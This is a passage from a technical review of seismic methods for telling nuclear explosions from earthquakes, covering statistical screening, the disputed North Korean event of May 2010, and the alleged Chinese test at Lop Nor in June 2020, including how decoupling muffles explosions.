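| 0.04 and 0.04 | kept | kept | removed (0.012) |

Fisher's method can combine two pieces of moderate evidence, as in the last row, but it can also let a high p-value on one test offset a low one on another test that should be decisive. The middle row could be a deep earthquake with weak surface waves, which gives a p-value of 0.01 for depth and 0.9 for mb:Ms. An analyst who trusts the depth should remove the event, as Tippett's method does. Tippett's method seems the better fit for screening, where each test is used to find a contradiction.

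Tippett's method and the data centre's rule are both safer than Fisher's method if the tests share errors. In the extreme case, two tests always give the same p-value. The second then adds no information, but Fisher's method counts it as new evidence and wrongly removes about 6.2% of explosions instead of 2.5%. Tippett's method removes only about 1.3%, and the data centre's rule removes 2.5%. Shared errors therefore reduce the number of explosions wrongly removed when any test can decide.

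Real measurements used in different tests may well share errors. The data centre uses an event's depth to calculate mb, so a wrong depth can affect both the depth test and mb:Ms. Anderson and Selby presented the two methods for tests that measure separate physical effects. They demonstrated them with real mb:Ms data and a simulated depth test, and left a trial with real depth data for later. The data centre still treats a single positive score as enough to decide.

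### Classifying with several discriminants at once

Other methods model how the measurements vary together, as the linear discriminant function does for P/S ratios. They can detect an unusual combination of measurements that are each ordinary on their own. Anderson and Taylor's example is a person who is 6 feet tall and weighs 120 pounds.

To model the combination, an analyst needs the *covariance matrix*, which records how much each measurement varies and how closely each pair varies together. With many measurements and few events, the estimate becomes unstable. Anderson and Taylor's remedy, regularisation, blends it with a simpler matrix. In the basic form, for *p* measurements with an estimated matrix *S*, they use

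Σ = (1 − λ)*S* + λ(tr *S* / *p*)*I*,

where tr *S* / *p* is the average variance, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a number between 0 and 1. A small λ was enough to steady the results, and a large one made them worse because it discarded real correlations.

*A Mathematical Statistics Formulation of the Teleseismic Explosion Identification Problem* (Anderson, Fagan and colleagues, 2007) combined this approach with p-values. The method calculates a p-value for each discriminant, assuming the event is an explosion, then classifies the event from all the p-values together. The paper demonstrated it on 102 events with an mb between 5 and 6.5, much larger than most of the events that are hard to classify.

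The event categorization matrix compares an event with each known category, such as explosions, shallow earthquakes and deep earthquakes. It rejects a category if the event would be too unusual for it. If only one category remains, the event gets that label. If several remain, the event is labelled "indeterminate", and if none remain, "undefined". The data centre's rule does not distinguish between indeterminate and undefined events.

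The method needs a complete set of measurements, which small events rarely have. Koermer, Carmichael and Williams (2024), in *Bayesian Event Categorization Matrix Approach for Explosion Monitoring*, developed a version that can learn from incomplete records. It fills each gap with thousands of random values that fit the measurements it does have, and averages the results. It then calculates the probability of each category from Bayes' rule:

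P(category | data) ∝ P(data | category) × P(category).

The last term is the *prior*, the probability of the category before anyone looks at the measurements. The user also sets a penalty for each kind of mistake, and the program chooses the label with the lowest expected penalty.

The team tested it on 280 real events: 155 explosions, 99 shallow earthquakes and 26 deep ones. With five discriminants, 54% of the values were missing, and only 25 events had all five. The results below are averages over 250 random divisions of the data into training and test sets.

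| Method | Explosions missed | Earthquakes called explosions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, complete records only | 51% | 1% |
| Bayesian, complete records only | 41% | 3% |
| Bayesian, all records | 12% | 18% |
| Bayesian, all records, missed explosion costs twice as much | 9% | 24% |

Incomplete records clearly helped to find explosions, but they also led to many more false alarms. The earlier method did poorly partly because Koermer and colleagues did not include an "indeterminate" category in their comparison, so an event that fitted both explosions and earthquakes counted as not being an explosion. The data centre would keep such an event in its bulletin.

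The prior is a bigger obstacle to using these results in monitoring. It came from the training data, in which more than half the events were explosions. With that prior, and with a missed explosion counted as twice as bad as a false alarm, the program would choose "explosion" even if an explosion were only 0.4 times as likely as an earthquake to produce the measurements. In the data centre's bulletin for 2012 to 2024, about one event in 76,000 above mb 3.5 was a known nuclear test. With a prior that low and the same weighting of errors, an explosion would have to be 38,000 times as likely as an earthquake to produce the measurements before the program chose "explosion".

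A monitoring agency could offset this by giving far more weight to a missed test. How much more is a political choice, and governments may disagree about it. The data centre's rule avoids that disagreement because it uses no prior and no explicit weights for errors.

Missing values can also cause errors because the Bayesian program treats gaps as random. Small explosions are more likely to have gaps, since fewer stations record them clearly. Koermer and colleagues found that for one discriminant, the average for explosions with complete records differed markedly from the average for all explosions. Their program still did better with the incomplete records than without them.

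### Events that fit no known category

A program that must choose among known categories will give every event one of their labels, even if the event resembles none of them. Koermer and colleagues therefore added a check on whether the event would be typical of the chosen category. If an event fails the check, the version with several categories marks it as an outlier for further analysis. The version that only decides between "explosion" and "not an explosion" marks it as "not an explosion", which could be a serious mistake if the event was a nuclear test carried out in an unusual way. Their experiments included no events from outside the known categories, so they did not measure how well the check finds such events.

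The data centre's rule handles some unfamiliar events well. It has no category for a mine collapse, but a collapse stays in the bulletin unless some measurement excludes an explosion. Its weakness is unfamiliar explosions. *Investigation of Full Moment Tensor Solutions for Earthquakes and Announced Nuclear Tests* defines screening as rejecting the hypothesis of "a single explosion source", but in practice the tests reject only the hypothesis of a single explosion that resembles those in the reference set. An explosion in rock that produced exceptionally strong surface waves could fail to resemble them, and the program would remove it as if it were an earthquake.

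Better measurements of the source could reduce both problems. In *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets*, Ogden, Selby and colleagues (2025) say that mb:Ms screens out about 40% of events, and they are studying moment tensors as an additional way to characterise events. But most unclassified events are small, and small events often have too few clear recordings for a reliable moment tensor estimate.

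## The disputed North Korean event of 12 May 2010

On 12 May 2010, shortly after nine in the morning local time, a seismic event with a magnitude of about 1.4 took place near North Korea's nuclear test site. The treaty's stations did not detect it, so the data centre had nothing to screen. Seismologists looked for it because of some radioactive gas, and found it in the recordings of other networks more than four years after it happened. Since then, some have classified it as a small nuclear explosion and others as an earthquake, partly from the same recordings.

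### Radioactive xenon and barium

Between 13 and 23 May 2010, four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon or its decay products in air that had passed over North Korea a few days earlier. De Geer argued in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (2012) that the source was a small underground nuclear test.

On 13 May, the activity of xenon-135 at Geojin, just south of the North Korean border, was about four times that of xenon-133. Xenon-135's half-life is nine hours and xenon-133's is five days, so this ratio halves about every ten hours. A few days earlier, the ratio must have been far higher than the 0.3 to 0.5 that De Geer calculated for a power reactor.

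The station on Okinawa detected barium-140 for eight days. Barium is a solid, so the rock around an underground explosion should hold it back, and the stations found no iodine or tellurium, which usually accompany it. De Geer proposed that the barium had left the ground as a gas, xenon-140, which has a half-life of 14 seconds and turns into barium within minutes. He argued that only an explosion could drive the gas out that quickly and leave the other products behind.

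Barium-140 decays into lanthanum-140, and the proportion of lanthanum rises at a known rate, so the ratio of the two can be used to date the event. The first Okinawa sample gave an estimated time of 06:00 on 11 May (UTC, as are all times below), with a range from the start of 10 May to the start of 12 May. That range depended on a correction for gamma rays that reach the detector at the same time. Without the correction, the range would have started three and a half days later. The range also covered only one standard error either way, which left roughly a one-in-three chance that the true time lay outside it.

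De Geer had no seismic event to match. He estimated that the yield was below 50 tonnes, or up to about 200 tonnes if a cavity had muffled the explosion. The 50-tonne limit came from advice that the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR gave by telephone, according to workshop slides by Richards (2015), in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*.

He also suggested an earlier test in mid-April, because one form of xenon was scarcer at Geojin than a single fresh explosion would explain. A North Korean newspaper had reported on 12 May that the country's scientists had achieved nuclear fusion on 15 April. Wright (2013) investigated the claim in *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010*, using models of the winds and of xenon decay. Later work explained the xenon without an April test.

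### The first seismic search

Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, looked for a signal on the five days in De Geer's scenarios, 14 to 16 April and 10 to 11 May. They used data from MDJ, the Chinese station about 370 kilometres from the test site.

Their method, cross-correlation, slides the recording of a known event along the continuous record and measures how well the two match at each moment. If *x* is the known recording, or template, and *y* the stretch of record under it, the correlation is

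*x*·*y* / √((*x*·*x*)(*y*·*y*)).

Two explosions at nearly the same place produce waves of similar shape, so comparing a new recording with a template from an earlier explosion can reveal signals too weak to see. The correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for unrelated noise. If *x* is the template and *y* is the new signal, α = (*x*·*y*)/(*x*·*x*) gives the size of the new signal relative to the template. Adding log₁₀ α to the template's magnitude gives the new event's magnitude.

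To test the method, they used the 2006 nuclear test as a template and detected the 2009 test with a correlation of 0.20. No correlation on the five days exceeded 0.07. They concluded that no explosion above about a tonne, in firm contact with the rock, occurred near the test site on those days. De Geer's limit of 50 tonnes was therefore far too high.

The event happened about nine minutes after the search period ended. A longer search at MDJ might still have missed it. For the two days in May, the calculation gave upper limits between magnitude 1.4 and 1.7, about the size of the event, and waves from another event were arriving at MDJ when the signal from this one was due.

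### Zhang and Wen's explosion

Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen found the event and published it in 2015, in a paper that Richards reproduced in part. They searched all of April and May 2010 in the records of seven Chinese stations within 200 kilometres of the test site. Their method correlates these records with templates from the 2009 and 2013 tests, then adds up the correlations from all the stations for each point on a grid of possible locations.

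One event exceeded Zhang and Wen's threshold, at 00:08:45 on 12 May. The best-matching location was 844 metres south and 227 metres west of the 2009 test, with a stated precision of 350 metres. To estimate that precision, Zhang and Wen, in *Electronic Supplement to Seismological Evidence for a Low-Yield Nuclear Test*, shrank the signal of the 2013 test about 15,000-fold and added the background noise of the 2010 event. This method estimates how far noise could shift the location of a small explosion at the test site, but not the error for a different kind of source or one several kilometres away, whose waves would have a different shape.

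Zhang and Wen classified the event using P/S ratios from SMT, a borehole station about 120 kilometres from the test site, and compared it with two nuclear tests and three earthquakes. The ratios for the nuclear tests differed from those for the earthquakes above 2 hertz, while the ratios for the 2010 event differed only above 5 hertz. They expected something like this because earlier studies had found that the difference between small explosions and earthquakes appears at higher frequencies. But they had only three earthquakes to compare, and they gave no classification rule or error rate.

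They estimated a yield of 2.9 tonnes, give or take 0.8. The magnitude formulas behind this estimate amount to

*m* = 4.25 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y* − 0.7875 log₁₀(*h* / 120*Y*^(1/3)),

where *Y* is the yield in kilotonnes and *h* the depth in metres. For a magnitude of 1.44 and a depth of 230 metres, this gives about 2.8 tonnes. The depth was a guess, the height of the ground above a tunnel that they assumed the testers had used. At 60 metres the formula gives about 1 tonne. The first part of the formula also came from a Russian Arctic test site and applied to explosions of at least a kilotonne. The stated margin of 0.8 tonnes is therefore much too narrow.

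In *International Monitoring System Correlation Detection at the North Korean Nuclear Test Site* (2015), Sean Ford and William Walter of Livermore confirmed that an event had occurred. They found its signal in open data from the NECESS array, a temporary network in north-east China. Cross-correlation did not detect the event at the treaty's own stations, though they calculated that it should have if the event had the location and magnitude that Zhang and Wen claimed. This is a good reason to doubt that combination of location and magnitude, but it doesn't rule out an explosion that was smaller, at another depth or a few kilometres away.

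38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) reviewed satellite images of the test site from 2009 to 2011 and found that they added to the suspicion of a test but were inconclusive. The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis, in 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015), called a test in May 2010 a reasonable hypothesis but did not accept it, mainly because of objections to the methods.

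### The earthquake verdict of 2017

The most detailed case for an earthquake came in 2017 from Kim, Richards and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*. They measured P/S ratios on about 500 seismograms and obtained recordings from the Dongbei network, which had operated just north of the North Korean border from 2004 to 2011. Ideally, one station would have recorded the event, earthquakes in the region and known nuclear tests. The team had no such station:

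| Stations | Earthquakes | Nuclear tests | Event of 12 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDJ | yes | yes | hidden by another event |
| Dongbei network | not available to the team | 2006 and 2009 | yes |
| NECESS array | yes | none | clear at one station |

They therefore trained a linear discriminant function at MDJ and applied it to two Dongbei stations in a similar direction from the test site. The reference set was 12 earthquakes and 12 explosions. The explosions were three nuclear tests, four single charges of one or two tonnes, and five industrial blasts. With the ratios at 6, 7, 8 and 9 hertz from all three directions of motion, the function was

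*D* = −4.33 + 14.43*r*₆ − 16.77*r*₇ − 12.04*r*₈ + 45.91*r*₉.

A positive score means an explosion. The expected error rate was 0.57% for this function and 1.15% for a second function that used only vertical motion. Both functions classified the two nuclear tests recorded by the Dongbei network as explosions and the event of 12 May as an earthquake.

Kim and colleagues also read Zhang and Wen's measurements for SMT off a published graph and put them into the vertical function. It classified all the known events correctly and again classified the 2010 event as an earthquake. The recording from the NECESS array also indicated an earthquake. *The Seismic Event in North Korea on 12 May 2010*, an earlier abstract by Koch, Kim and colleagues (2016), had reached the same conclusion using frequencies from 5 to 10 hertz, so the result does not depend on the exact frequency band.

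The comparison with explosions of similar size also favours an earthquake. The event's P/S ratio, averaged over 6 to 9 hertz, was lower than that of any of the four small single charges. But above 11 hertz, its ratios rose towards those of explosions. The team gave these frequencies less weight because the noise at one station was stronger than the S waves. The nuclear tests also had much higher ratios at the same stations and frequencies.

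To locate the event, the team compared S-wave signals and, separately, the arrival times of P and S waves. Both methods put it south-west of the 2009 test, and the team's best estimate of the distance was 4 to 10 kilometres. But the data were poor. The S-wave comparison left timing errors of about 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.04 in the group's other work in China, and the stations all lay on one side of the event. The team was fairly confident that the distance was more than one kilometre, but less sure of the rest.

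### How far to trust the error rate

The 0.57% error rate applies only to new events at MDJ that resemble the reference set, so it may not hold for the 2010 event. That event was recorded elsewhere and was smaller than any of the 12 earthquakes. The weakest of those earthquakes had a magnitude of 2.5, and its waves were about ten times as strong as those from the 2010 event.

Even at MDJ, the rate is too low. As with the group's 2018 function, the team had to estimate many quantities (18 here) from only 24 events. The function therefore partly fits chance features of those events and separates them better than it would separate new ones. A standard correction for small samples raises the two rates to about 1.4% and 2.5%. The team also picked the frequencies that worked best on the same events, although neighbouring bands did almost as well.

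Using the function at other stations is a larger problem. Suppose that local rock at a station raises the logarithm of the P/S ratio by 0.1 at 9 hertz, which is about 26%, and lowers it by as much at 7 and 8 hertz. The score then rises by

4.59 + 1.68 + 1.20 ≈ 7.5.

The average earthquake lies 12.8 below the boundary for being classified as an explosion, and this modest station effect would move it more than halfway there. An effect in the opposite direction would make an explosion look more like an earthquake.

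Kim and colleagues tested this with the NECESS array, where they had six earthquakes and six explosions. By the statistical guideline they cite, that is too few for a reliable function. A function trained on NECESS recordings and applied to those from MDJ classified all 12 explosions correctly but misclassified about half the earthquakes as explosions. The MDJ function, applied to NECESS recordings, classified all six earthquakes correctly but misclassified two of four explosions as earthquakes, which is the kind of error that would make the 12 May verdict wrong. The team blamed poor recordings and uncertainty about what some of the events were. Four explosions are too few to give an error rate, but after this test 0.57% can't be taken as the chance that the verdict is wrong.

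The function correctly classified both nuclear tests recorded at the Dongbei stations. But those tests were hundreds of times stronger than the 2010 event, so noise barely affected their signals.

The team concluded only that the event appeared to be an earthquake, based on more data than Zhang and Wen had used, and wrote that it was not claiming "rigorous evidence" of one. It also pointed out that an unusually deep earthquake, or an explosion fired in stages or at the surface, might not fit either of the function's two groups.

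They also considered a muffled explosion and thought it unlikely, because a charge in the middle of a cavity should produce an even higher P/S ratio than one packed in rock. A charge near the cavity wall might make stronger S waves. In a 1960 experiment in Kyrgyzstan with a one-tonne charge placed off-centre, S waves were about as strong as P waves near 10 hertz. But if the 2010 event had been an explosion of this kind, its S waves should have weakened at low frequencies, and the Dongbei recordings don't show that.

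### The re-examination of 2025

The team had planned to train a new function on Dongbei earthquakes once those recordings became available. *Low Magnitude Seismicity in the Vicinity of the North Korean Test Site* (2020) reports that researchers at the same observatory had prepared six years of data from the network's 17 stations. Zhang and Wen returned to the event at a 2023 conference, this time with Dongbei data, and maintained their conclusion.

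*Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* (April 2025) built a reference set of small events from the Dongbei recordings. Software picked out the waves and located the events, and satellite images helped to check which were explosions. The study then compared the 2010 event with the reference events and past nuclear tests, station by station, using P/S ratios and the shape of the P waves. It classified the 2010 event as a small explosion within 2 kilometres of the 2009 test.

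| | Zhang and Wen, 2015 | Kim and colleagues, 2017 | *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference earthquakes | 3, at the station that recorded the event | 12, at a different station | new set from the Dongbei network |
| Comparison | ratios above 5 Hz, no fixed rule | one function, 6 to 9 Hz | each station separately |
| Distance from 2009 test | 0.9 km | 4 to 10 km | under 2 km |
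| Verdict | explosion | earthquake | explosion |

### Why the verdicts differ

The choice of reference events seems to matter most. At SMT, both groups used the same measurements and overlapping frequency bands. The event's ratios looked high compared with three earthquakes recorded at SMT, but ordinary compared with 12 earthquakes recorded at MDJ. The choice of band therefore can't fully explain the disagreement, although a wider band that included frequencies above 11 hertz would have strengthened the case for an explosion.

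For the Dongbei stations, the two studies differ mainly on whether one function can serve every station. Kim and colleagues plotted their ratios against magnitude, found no clear trend and made no correction for size. The 2025 study found that the values separating explosions from earthquakes do change with magnitude, noise and station. If that is right, larger earthquakes recorded at MDJ are a poor standard for a magnitude 1.4 event recorded at a Dongbei station.

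The disagreement over location comes from the P waves. The 2025 study found that the 2010 event's P waves closely matched those of the nuclear tests, and used that match to locate the event. The 2017 team could not find P-wave correlations good enough to use, and took this as a further hint that the event was somewhere else or of another type. Location and classification are linked because nearby sources tend to produce similar waves. A close match to a nuclear test is therefore evidence partly of a shared location and only partly of an explosion.

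The later study corrected the weakest step in the earlier one, which makes an explosion somewhat more likely. But the absence of a quarry in satellite images doesn't prove that a reference event was an earthquake, although the presence of one can confirm a blast. Small shallow events of known cause are also scarce in this area. Jemberie (2025), in *Machine-Learning Event Classification in North-East China using augmented data*, trained a neural network on events near the test site. The network identified 83% of events deeper than 5 kilometres but only 62% of the less numerous shallow ones. The labels for these events were themselves based on the assumption that the deep ones were earthquakes and the shallow ones explosions.

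### Linking the event to the gas

Even if the event was an explosion, it could have been a few tonnes of ordinary explosive used to dig a tunnel. The case for a nuclear test depends on the radioactive gas having come from this event.

The event falls just outside De Geer's original range but inside a later one from a Finnish group, which dated the barium and lanthanum to between 09:00 on 11 May and 13:00 on 13 May, with 95% confidence. The chance of an unrelated event in those 52 hours depends on how common such events were. Zhang and Wen found one in two months, which would make the chance about 4%. Kim and colleagues searched two years of NECESS data for similar signals and found no other near the test site, which would lower the chance to 0.3%. These figures are rough because a search for similar waveforms can miss other small earthquakes nearby, but the timing is still some evidence that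 the event produced the barium and lanthanum.

The sizes are harder to reconcile, because a yield of 1 to 3 tonnes is far below the 50 to 200 tonnes that De Geer considered. However, De Geer estimated that the amount of gas that escaped immediately was about what a one-tonne explosion produces, give or take a factor of ten. A very small test could have released that much if a large share of its gas leaked out.

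In 2019 Karl Koch and Christoph Pilger reported weak infrasound signals that may have come from the event. Stations in South Korea, Russia and Japan recorded them from about the right direction and at about the right time. At the Russian station, noise produced a similar signal only once or twice a week. But infrasound from an explosion of a few tonnes 230 metres underground should not be detectable hundreds of kilometres away. If the signals did come from this event, the source was probably much shallower, or gas burst out through a tunnel.

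Kim and colleagues still had no explosion to explain the gas. They noted that such a conflict between seismic and radionuclide evidence could justify an on-site inspection.

### Later earthquakes around the test site

Small earthquakes near the test site have since become common. Xingli Fan and colleagues counted 1,399 local earthquakes between 2008 and 2025 in a study in *Science*, which Phelan (2026) describes in *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines*. The sustained activity began on 23 September 2017, three weeks after the last nuclear test, and was still continuing in May 2025. By contrast, earthquakes after nuclear tests in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk usually died away within days or weeks.

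The period includes May 2010, but Phelan's article does not mention the disputed event or how the catalogue classifies it. The large total also does not make an earthquake in 2010 more likely. Fan and colleagues attribute the activity to old faults that the tests reactivated, and North Korea had carried out only two announced tests by May 2010, both far smaller than the 2017 test.

The new earthquakes could still help, because they are small local events of the kind that both sides lacked. But the Dongbei stations closed in 2011, so they can't be used to compare the new earthquakes directly with the 2010 event. The earthquakes will also make the next case harder, because a new explosion of a few tonnes would now be one small event among many. Fan and colleagues warn that earthquakes years after a test can blur the distinction between explosions and natural events.

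## Small and muffled explosions, and the Lop Nor event of June 2020

The treaty's stations missed the event of May 2010. In June 2020 one of them, in Kazakhstan, recorded a weak signal from the region of Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site. In February 2026 US officials said it came from a secret nuclear test. China denied this, and seismologists outside the US government could neither confirm a test nor rule one out.

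### Detecting, locating and identifying an event

An event has to be larger to be located well than to be detected, and larger still to be identified. Analysts can detect an event if its signal stands out from the noise at just one station. To locate it well, they need arrival times from several stations on different sides of it. To identify the cause, they also have to measure weaker parts of the signal, such as the S waves and surface waves of an explosion.

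One station can still give a rough location. S waves fall further behind P waves the farther they travel, so the time between their arrivals gives the distance. An array, a group of sensors spread over a few kilometres, can measure the direction the waves come from. But at 720 kilometres, roughly the distance from the Kazakh station to Lop Nor, an error of two degrees in direction moves the estimated location by 25 kilometres.

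The CTBTO's figure of about 500 tonnes is a threshold for identifying events, although the organisation has also described it as a threshold for detecting them. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, quote its statement of 6 February 2026 that the network could detect explosions of 500 tonnes or more and had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question. Eleven days later, the CTBTO described 500 tonnes as the level for "identifying" such events and reported that the network had detected two very small events. The statements can both be true because the first ruled out only detections consistent with a nuclear test.

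The magnitude formula that Zhang and Wen used for the 2010 event gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. For an explosion packed into rock at a standard depth for its size, it reduces to

*m* = 4.25 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*,

where *Y* is the yield in kilotonnes.

| Yield | Magnitude |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes | 4.25 |
| 500 tonnes | 4.0 |
| 100 tonnes | 3.5 |
| 10 tonnes | 2.75 |

The formula comes from larger explosions at a Russian site, so the lower rows are extrapolations. Still, it gives 500 tonnes a magnitude close to the one at which the bulletin starts to miss events around Lop Nor. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, counted more than 5,000 bulletin events in the wider region between 2003 and 2025. As magnitude falls below about 4.0, the count rises more slowly than the number of earthquakes should.

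All three limits vary from place to place. The finished network should have at least three primary stations within 20 degrees, or about 2,200 kilometres, of any point on a continent. Three primary stations must also detect an event for it to enter the bulletin, so where only three are in range, noise at one of them can keep an event out. Some paths through the Earth weaken the waves more than others, and hard rock at the source produces stronger waves than soft rock.

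The type of station matters too. Averaging the signals from an array's sensors cancels much of the noise, and in theory lowers the detection limit by a factor equal to the square root of the number of sensors. Sixteen sensors could then detect waves a quarter as strong as one sensor could, which by the formula above means an explosion about six times smaller, though the gain is less in practice.

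A test below the identification level could still be useful to a weapons programme. A 2012 study by the US National Academies, summarised in Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026), concluded that a state could use tests under 100 tonnes for safety experiments and to develop simple low-yield devices, and tests between 100 tonnes and 1 kilotonne to try out improved weapon designs.

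### Decoupling

Testers might also keep a larger test below the limit by decoupling it, which means muffling the explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. An explosion packed into rock crushes and cracks the rock and sends out a strong pulse. In a large cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the wall, so the pressure on the wall is lower. If the pressure is low enough, the rock flexes and springs back without breaking, and far less energy leaves as seismic waves.

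The chamber volume needed to muffle an explosion is proportional to the yield, so the radius grows with the cube root of the yield. Kitov gives a radius of about 20 metres for 1 kilotonne, which means a volume of about 33,500 cubic metres. By the same rule, 400 tonnes would need a radius of about 15 metres and a volume of about 13,400 cubic metres.

The United States tried decoupling with a nuclear device, in a test called Sterling, inside a salt dome in Mississippi. It used a cavity left by an earlier explosion. According to the 2012 study, the largest reduction on record is a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and in other rock one should expect 20 to 40. Chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities gave only 5 to 10, Kitov reports, because a sphere muffles best. An explosion that looked like 10 tonnes could therefore have had any of these true yields:

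| Setting | Reduction | True yield |
|---|---|---|
| No cavity | 1 | 10 tonnes |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 | 50 to 100 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 200 to 400 tonnes |
| Salt dome, best on record | 70 | 700 tonnes |

According to the 2012 study, a tester probably could not count on any particular row, because uncertainty about the actual amount of decoupling is "a difficult technical challenge". The tester has to choose the cavity in advance and learns how well it works only after foreign stations have recorded the result. The yield may also be larger than expected. Rodgers and Bermudez cite Coulomb-C, an American safety test in 1957 that unexpectedly produced 500 tonnes. A cavity dug for a much smaller explosion would not have muffled it well.

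Anyone hiding a test must also contain the gas. Kitov points out that vaporised material can seep through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that no seismometer detected. Thick salt seals much better, so the best places for decoupling are also the best for containing the gas.

Sources disagree on whether Lop Nor is such a place. Rodgers and Bermudez consider it geologically suited because it lies in a salt lake. Liang writes that China's tests at its former site were in granite and other rock, for which the lower factors apply. A salt lake at the surface does not mean there is thick salt at test depth, so the factor of 70 seems a poor guide to what China could have achieved there.

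### Lowering the detection limit with old recordings

Cross-correlation, the method that found the 2010 event, can detect signals well below the ordinary limit. The data centre's standard detector compares the recording's average strength over a short window with its average over a long one, and registers an arrival when the ratio passes a set value. It works for a signal of any shape, but a signal weaker than the noise barely changes the ratio.

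Correlation also uses the signal's shape, so random noise that doesn't match the template largely cancels out. If the signal's amplitude is a fraction *a* of the noise and the template has *n* independent values, the result stands out from the noise by a factor of roughly

*a*√*n*.

With *a* = 0.1 and *n* = 2,500, that is a factor of 5. Kitov reports sensitivity of the same order, for a signal a tenth as strong as the noise, in computer-generated noise. Real noise contains other seismic waves, some of which resemble the template, and the method does badly soon after a large earthquake.

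The new event also has to be close to the old one, which according to Kitov means within several kilometres for stations at regional distances and tens of kilometres for distant ones. Matching therefore helps most at test sites. Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore wrote in a 2020 report, cited by Liang, that templates from known sites might let the network detect explosions of a few tonnes or less. A government would remove this advantage by moving its test to a new valley. A station that opened after China's last declared test, in 1996, also has no recording of a Chinese test to use as a template.

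A more sensitive detector also produces more accidental matches. In a search around Lop Nor, Kitov let each station register one detection a minute and allowed arrival times to be off by up to 2 seconds either way. If the detections were random, a second station would have one in the right 4-second window about once in 15 tries, and two further stations would both have one about once in 225. With 1,440 detections a day at the first station, three stations would match by chance about six times a day. Kitov therefore weighted each station by how often it records events in that area and required a minimum total weight.

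In earlier trials of this method, analysts reviewed the extra events and found that enough of them met the data centre's own criteria to enlarge the bulletin by 50% to 70%. But matching can only show that something happened near the template event, and an analyst still needs clear waves to find out what it was.

### The accusation of February 2026

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them. He also said that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaching its obligations as a signatory.

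Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 UTC. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, quotes him as saying there was very little possibility that it was "anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion". Yeaw said that the test had produced a nuclear yield but did not say how large. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

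Yeaw also declined to tell Brumfiel whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. The answer would affect how strongly the signal supports the claim of a test. If satellites or intercepted messages had pointed to a test at Lop Nor on 22 June, a seismic event at the right place and time would be strong support. If analysts had instead searched years of recordings for anything odd near the site, they would probably have found something eventually. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, noted on the day of Yeaw's talk that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the claim.

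### One station and an explosion-like ratio

The Norwegian institute NORSAR found the signal independently. The signal's P waves were strong compared with its S waves, as expected from an explosion. But NORSAR said that natural earthquakes can look the same, especially with only one good station, and that it could not locate the event precisely. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told Brumfiel that he did not see "really strong conclusive evidence" either way.

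The single-station error rates that Kong and colleagues found in the American experiments imply that an explosion is about 6.5 times as likely as an earthquake to produce an explosion-like ratio. If small earthquakes in an area outnumbered explosions by 100 to 1, an event with such a ratio would still be an earthquake about 15 times out of 16. These figures are only a rough guide to Lop Nor, where the error rates could be quite different and have not been published, because the stations in the experiments were much closer and measured higher frequencies.

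The reference set is also a poor match for the 2020 event in magnitude. The ten documented tests at Lop Nor from 1990 to 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Even the smallest produced waves about 140 times as strong as those of the 2020 event.

An explosion also need not be nuclear. By the formula above, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to a 10-tonne explosion without a cavity, and Dando suggested perhaps tens of tonnes. Mines routinely set off larger blasts. Dando thought a large cavity could have hidden hundreds of tonnes or even a kilotonne, but the signal itself contains no evidence of one.

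### Two events 12 seconds apart

Yeaw spoke of a single explosion, but the CTBTO reported two events, 12 seconds and about 59 kilometres apart, near 40.65° N, 89.22° E and 41.08° N, 89.63° E. It said that both were far below 500 tonnes and that it was "not possible to assess the cause" with confidence from this data alone.

*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), published in August by the German foreign policy institute SWP, later used the second event as evidence against China. It suggests that a muffled explosion went off in a cavity and that the cavity's later collapse caused the second signal. It takes 10 tonnes as the State Department's estimate of the apparent yield, multiplies this by 20 to 40 to account for decoupling, and gets 200 to 400 tonnes. It argues that a yield this large strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments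 are smaller.

This argument is circular because the yield is large only if one assumes a muffled explosion. The event might instead have been 10 tonnes of ordinary explosive or a small earthquake. SWP itself calls the evidence inconclusive.

The collapse is also doubtful. If the CTBTO's coordinates are right, the two signals came from places 59 kilometres apart, too far for one to be the collapse of a cavity left by the other. But locations for such weak events may be badly wrong. A much stronger earthquake struck near the city of Ürümqi 80 minutes later. The data centre located it from 19 P waves, yet EMSC, a European centre that collects earthquake data, lists it about 44 kilometres from that location. If two catalogues can differ by that much on a magnitude 4 event, the two signals from Lop Nor could have come from the same place.

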